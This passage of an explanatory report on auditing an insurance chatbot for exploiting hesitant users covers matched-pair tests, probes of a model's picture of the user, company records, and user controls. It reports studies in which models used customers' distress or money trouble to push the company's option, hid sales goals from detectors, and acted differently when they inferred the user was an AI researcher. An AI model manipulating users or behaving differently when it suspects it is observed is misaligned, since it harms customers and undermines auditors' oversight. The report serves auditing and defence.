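It would be a good result if the assistant asked hesitant users more questions without pressuring them more. Responding to a deleted draft by explaining what each plan pays for might also help, although the company shouldn't have collected the draft. Recommending plan B more often would be hard to defend, since neither "I guess" nor a 40-second delay changes which plan suits the user. If the assistant applies more pressure even under neutral instructions, it probably learned to do so in training. If the cues make no difference, the auditor should check how often the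 assistant pressures users overall, because it may be pressing everyone equally.

Auditors may also have to hide who they are. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that some models behave differently when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher or works for certain AI organizations. For example, some became less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. An auditor who uses a work email address may therefore get different answers than a customer would.

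### What existing tests have found

In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. With an openly stated goal, the nine open models pushed that option in 54% of replies, up from 14% without the goal, and the three Gemini models did so in 86 to 91%. GPT-6.1-sol pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies under any instructions, so a developer can evidently train a model to resist such instructions.

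Across the open models, the goal raised exploitation by 6.7 points more for distressed customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't. For the newest Gemini model, the figures were 19.4 and 21.6. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew it well. The effect therefore depends on the kind of weakness, and results for anxiety may not carry over to indecision. The experiment included no Claude models. All of the customers stated their situation in words, so it doesn't show what models do with a delay note or a deleted draft.

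Older benchmarks score manipulation more generally. DarkBench (2025) tested for dark patterns, which are design tricks that steer users against their own interests. It found them in 48% of replies from 14 models to 660 prompts, according to *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026). *CogManip* (2026) ran 13 models through 1,000 multi-turn scenarios, and an AI judge scored them on 15 manipulative strategies. Gemini-3.1-pro, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored worst, averaging above 30 points. More capable models tended to score worse, but GPT-5.4 was an exception.

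A company can't rely on such rankings to choose a safe model for selling insurance. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested models in several environments and found that their rankings in one didn't carry over to another. It also found that telling models about performance incentives had no effect. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, saw the most pushing from their open models (69%) when they offered points for success. They also instructed the model to think about what the customer wanted and feared, which may explain the difference.

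Benchmarks also measure what a model writes, which is a poor guide to how it affects people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some versions of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, while others had only a hidden goal. In conversations about public policy, the tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies with the instructions and 8.8% without them, yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. Conversations with simulated people contained more manipulative tactics than those with real people, so an audit that uses only simulated customers could overestimate how often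 an assistant uses them.

For the insurance assistant, the matched-pair test would show whether hesitation changes the assistant's behavior. The company would still need a trial with real people to learn whether that change leads them to make worse choices.

### Reading the model's picture of the user

An assistant might guess that a user is undecided without saying so. Researchers look for such guesses in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple program that learns to predict something about the user from those numbers. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

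Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes to read a Llama model's guesses about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user played a given role, such as an older adult. After each conversation they added the words "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the Llama model's activations at the end. They trained the probes on 80% of the conversations, and the probes were right 94 to 98% of the time on the rest.

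The researchers could also change the guess by shifting the activations in a chosen direction. When someone asked how to get to Hawaii, the model first offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its guess of the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because it shows that the guess can change the answer.

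Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, explains why the accuracy alone shows so little. A probe should be compared with a floor, which is how well someone could predict the answer from the wording of the conversation, and a ceiling, which is the best possible score:

Share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the words alone gave 60% accuracy and the ceiling was 100%, a probe that scored 80% would have made up half the difference. For Chen and colleagues' conversations, a simple text classifier reached 92 to 98%, about as high as the probes. The role-played users had made their traits obvious, so the scores can't show whether the model had formed a picture of the user.

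A probe for indecision could fail in the same way by detecting only the words "not sure". A better test would be to train the probe on hedges and then try it on delay notes, which share almost no wording with hedges. If the probe worked on both, the model would probably have a common internal representation of doubt.

Probes trained on obvious statements also do badly on ordinary chats. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026), such a probe scored 0.99 (macro-F1, as in the hesitancy tests) on artificial prompts but only 0.43 at predicting a Llama model's guesses about users in natural conversations. So the researchers started from real conversations. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about each user and compressed its activations into 128 numbers. They trained the compression so that a second copy of the model, with those numbers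 inserted but without the conversation, gave the same answers. Probes on these numbers scored 0.67 on natural conversations.

The method covers 13 traits, including whether the user seems stressed or frustrated, and researchers can change the model's guesses as well as read them. When they changed a Llama model's guess about a user from hostile to harmless, its refusal rate for the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. An auditor could run a similar matched-pair test inside the model for indecision by strengthening its guess that the user is undecided, keeping the conversation fixed, and measuring whether the assistant presses harder.

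Researchers using this method must choose the traits in advance, and Holmov and colleagues' list doesn't include indecision. Changing one trait often changed others too. The experiments used models of only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Repeating them on a commercial assistant requires access to its activations, which usually only the developer has.

Newer tools may remove the need for a list. Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes research on the insides of its models, describes a system in which one copy of a model turns activations into a written description and another copy tries to rebuild the activations from it. The descriptions have revealed guesses about users' gender and other traits. But the training explicitly rewards only accurate rebuilding, not faithful descriptions, so an auditor should treat the descriptions as leads to check. Auditors also have some leeway in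 when they read the activations, at least for emotion. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that the emotion in a user's prompt stayed detectable in a model's activations for hundreds of words or word fragments into its reply.

### Auditing the rest of the product

The insurance assistant could pass every test so far and still exploit hesitation. Suppose the company's app calculates a hesitation score from typing and mouse movements, and replaces the assistant's neutral instructions with ones that promote plan B when the score is high. The model treats hesitant and confident users alike whenever it has the same instructions, and a probe might find no sign in the model of which users are hesitating, because the app chooses the instructions before the model responds. The app could also use the score to change the price, show a countdown timer or send an email the next day.

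An outside auditor who only read conversations would probably miss this. When Jiang and colleagues told assistants to hide the sales goal, detectors could barely tell whether a push toward one option came from the company's instructions or the model's own preference, scoring 61% on open models and 53% on closed ones, where guessing scores 50%. Two people who judged 50 of these replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the detectors on replies written under a mix of sales instructions, including one to hide the goal, raised the score on closed models to 84%, but that is still weak grounds for accusing a company.

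To find out what happened, the auditor needs records from inside the company:

| Record | What the auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| A list of every event the app records | Whether it collects pauses or unsent text |
| The full input the model received, including hidden instructions and notes | Which cues reached the model |
| The rules that choose instructions, prices and offers | Whether hesitation changes any of them |
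| A map of where each cue goes and how long the company keeps it | Whether other teams or advertisers receive it |
| The signals used in training and product tests | Whether sales to hesitant users raise the reward |
| Commissions on each plan | Which way the company would want to steer users |
| Cancellations and complaints, grouped by hesitation score | Whether hesitant users end up worse off |

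Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require companies to register their assistants' commercial goals, so that an auditor could look up the goal instead of guessing it. A register would help only if someone checked it against the assistants' actual instructions.

Companies can falsify records or forget to record a data flow, so the auditor should test the live product too. A scripted browser could send the insurance assistant the same messages from two fresh accounts, typing steadily in one and stopping for 40 seconds in the other. The auditor would run both sessions at the same time, because prices can change by the hour, and compare the replies, prices and pop-ups. To check whether the product collects unsent text, the script could type a made-up phrase, delete it, and search the outgoing traffic for it, much as *Leaky Forms* did with email addresses. An auditor with access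 to the company's databases could search those as well.

AI agents might do some of the auditing. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) tested a browser agent on the steps websites require when people request their own data. The researchers compared its labels with human annotators' and checked the evidence it gave for them. A similar agent could check whether an assistant's privacy settings are hard to find, but it couldn't detect what the company does with a cue after receiving it.

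The auditor can do most of these checks with test accounts and totals, without reading thousands of customers' private conversations. For the rest, the company can remove names from the data. The auditor needs the right to choose the samples and the dates, because otherwise the company could leave out the week when it tried the countdown timer.

### What users could see and switch off

Chen and colleagues built their probes into a dashboard beside the chat. It showed the model's guesses about the user, with a confidence percentage for each, and let the user correct them and get a new answer. Nineteen people tried it, most of them highly educated. They strongly wanted to see the guesses (6.1 on a 7-point scale) and to control them (6.0), though several felt uncomfortable about being analyzed and seven worried about privacy.

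The controls revealed unfair treatment that the participants might not have noticed otherwise. Three got more detailed answers after telling the model they were male. One who asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day plan after setting their status to low. The guesses were right 78% of the time after six messages. Averaged over the whole conversation, they were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

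People can't easily tell from the conversation alone whether a chatbot is profiling them. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), researchers first had participants review their own chats with a companion chatbot and excerpts from other chats, and only later revealed that the chatbot had been keeping psychological profiles of its users. Some participants had begun to question whether replies they took as personal were programmed patterns, but they saw the profiles only when the researchers showed them.

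An insurance assistant would need only a short panel, not a full dashboard. The panel could show the assistant's guess that the user is unsure about coverage, the repeated question that led to the guess, and the section on coverage that the assistant added as a result. The user could correct the guess in one click. The panel should also show which plan earns the company more.

The user should be able to switch off separately:

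- the recording of pauses and typing
- the use of guesses about hesitation in replies
- the storage of those guesses after the conversation
- their use in training, prices or advertising

Access to unsent text should be off unless the user turns it on. An auditor can test each switch by turning it off and repeating the scripted sessions. If the assistant still behaves differently after a 40-second pause, the switch doesn't work.

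A panel can't replace the audit, partly because people may trust it too much. *Neural Transparency* (2025) gave people designing their own chatbots a display that predicted each chatbot's personality from its activations. Participants had misjudged 11 of the 15 analyzable traits, so they had reason to use the information. The display increased their trust but didn't change their behavior in the expected ways. If an insurance app's panel were wrong or incomplete, it could likewise make users more trusting without protecting them, so the auditor should compare what it displays with the company's records.
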